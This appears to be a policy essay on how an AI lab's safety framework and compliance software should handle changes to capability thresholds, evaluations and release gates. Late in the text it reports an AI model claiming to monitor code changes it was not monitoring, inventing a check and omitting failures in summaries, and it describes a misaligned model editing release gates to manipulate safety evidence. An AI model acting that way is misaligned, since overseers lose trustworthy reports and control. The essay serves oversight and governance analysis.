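Anthropic's threshold for AI research has had three wordings since February. In version 3.1, AI progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, in a way that "could lead" to even greater acceleration. By version 3.4, progress also had to be twice the fastest sustained rate Anthropic had observed without such help, and even greater acceleration had to be likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

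Anthropic reasonably explained that it wanted to exclude cases where AI contributes a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. Even with the new wording, the company announced in November that it had met the threshold. Still, a redline against the previous version shows only the latest change. The company should also publish a comparison with the text from a year earlier to show how far a threshold has moved.

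### Slower loosening than tightening

A company could also let changes that tighten a safeguard take effect at once, but delay changes that loosen one until it has published its reasons and a comparison of the old and new texts, and an outside reviewer has commented. A change that does both would count as loosening. Drug trials already have a similar rule for emergencies, which lets sponsors remove an immediate danger to patients before reviewers approve the change.

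Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. If the new CB-2 wording had been subject to the same 30-day period, it would have taken effect on 25 June, and Anthropic would have had to assess Opus 4.8 against the old wording. The delay would have caused Anthropic little difficulty, since it believed the model had crossed neither threshold, and would also have given Mowshowitz the clear statement he asked for whenever a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

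There is a precedent for keeping both texts visible. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. One covered the section as METR had received it, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR listed the differences between the versions and recommended the original to readers.

One problem with the arrangement is that a developer that can't easily loosen a rule will be reluctant to tighten one. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that if companies can never make rules more lenient, the rules can never be strict. He would allow loosening but demand much more evidence for it, especially when the company is responding to a pending event such as a release. A short, predictable delay is therefore better than a review with no deadline. The delay also shouldn't trap a company in a promise it has decided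 not to keep. Williams and Freund prefer honesty about such constraints, which a public explanation with a 30-day wait would allow.

Tightening a schedule can also do harm. If a lab suddenly halved the interval between evaluations, its staff might return to rushed tests. Schedule changes should probably take effect only when the people running the evaluations are ready.

Somebody other than the developer should decide whether a change loosens or tightens the framework, because that classification determines how much scrutiny the change gets. The rule also needs to bind the board, which could otherwise repeal it when it became inconvenient. Software can hold back a new value for 30 days, but it can't stop a board from ordering somebody to switch it on sooner. Under Anthropic's current policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto the choice of an outside reviewer, but the board only has to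 consult the Trust about changes to the policy. Requiring the Trust's approval for any loosening would help bind the board.

The rule seems worth adopting for capability thresholds and safeguards, where a mistaken loosening could do serious harm and a month's delay usually wouldn't. It would be excessive for fixing typos or updating addresses.

### What coding agents change

AI coding agents made it much cheaper to rewrite software in 2026. An agent can compare two versions of a framework, find the affected records, rewrite the logic and draft tests for it. A lab that once postponed adding a risk category because the engineering would take a month may no longer have that reason to delay.

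Engineering often took up only a small part of the time, though. In the invented clinical trial example, each software release needed 15 days of testing and paperwork, plus one day of engineering per change. If an agent cut that day to an hour, a release with one change would take just over 15 days instead of 16, or about 5 percent less. The agent would save much more time if it also did half of the testing and paperwork, but somebody would then have to decide whether to trust its work.

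Changing a test can also require new evidence from people. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must predict how well various RNA sequences work and design better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed the test with Anthropic, has given it to 57 skilled participants since 2018. Anthropic found that a newer measure, based only on predictions for the best 5 percent of sequences, separated recent models better.

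| Prediction score | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| All sequences (old measure) | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Top 5 percent (new measure) | −0.029 | 0.214 |

The two models rank in the opposite order on the new measure. Anthropic kept its official benchmarks on the old one, partly because there are no human scores on the new measure and partly to stay consistent with earlier reports. An agent could add the new measure to a compliance tool in minutes but could not supply the missing human results. If Dyno had to recruit another 57 people for up to three hours each, they would spend up to 171 hours in total.

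Staff would still need training on a new rule, and an outside auditor would have to examine it. This work may now be most of what still discourages revisions.

Agents also sometimes misreport their own work. Anthropic's examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers include one case where it claimed to be monitoring code changes when it wasn't, and another where it made up a check. It was much more honest than its predecessors on average. When summarising code work, it failed to mention failures in 3.7 percent of cases, compared with 27.6 percent for Mythos Preview. But even 3.7 percent is too high for a gate meant to stop a dangerous release.

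A lab would have a further reason for caution if its own models maintained the tool. One of the dangers Anthropic's policy describes is a misaligned model manipulating the evidence that people use to assess its safety. An agent that can edit release gates has an opportunity to do that. A person should approve every change to a gate, from an account the agent can't use. Better agents make gates easier to edit and therefore easier to loosen, which strengthens the case for outside review.

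### What to leave out of the software

The most reliable way to keep a judgement revisable may be to leave it out of the software. The software could handle the routine work around a decision, while experts make the decision and justify it in a written argument.

| Keep in software | Leave in a written argument |
|---|---|
| When the next risk report is due | Whether the evidence in it is convincing |
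| Whether the right people approved a release | Whether they were right to approve it |
| Which wording of a threshold applied | Whether a model has crossed it |
| Whether safety classifiers checked every conversation | Whether a determined attacker could get past them |

The last row of the table comes from a real failure. Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A field marked "classifiers deployed" would have stayed green throughout. A tool that compared the number of conversations with the number of classifier checks could have exposed the gap almost at once, without requiring any knowledge of biology.

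Capability tests are less suitable for automated gates. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, models have to design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none, so a gate that used the score would have treated the weaker model as more dangerous. Anthropic thinks the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't rely on this test for threshold decisions.

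Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests and lists for similar reasons. In version 2.0 of its framework, it stopped specifying evaluations in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It later called lists of controls for future capability levels "overly rigid".

Written arguments also have drawbacks. They are long, and a busy executive may read only the summary. The August risk report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic releases a model about every month and a half, or roughly eight a year. If every system card were as long as the one for Opus 4.8, that would be nearly 2,000 pages a year. A small team can read that much, but a board probably won't. Arguments can also persuade people for bad reasons, and if an expert leaves out an awkward result, no automatic check will catch it.

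A gate can reduce some of these risks without judging the argument. It could stay shut until a named reviewer had recorded "reached", "not reached" or "cannot rule out", linked the full argument, and answered a colleague's best objection. The dashboard would then show who decided and when, and a manager who wanted to know whether the model was safe would have to read the argument. Even the routine parts of the framework need dated versions, since Anthropic has changed its deadlines too.
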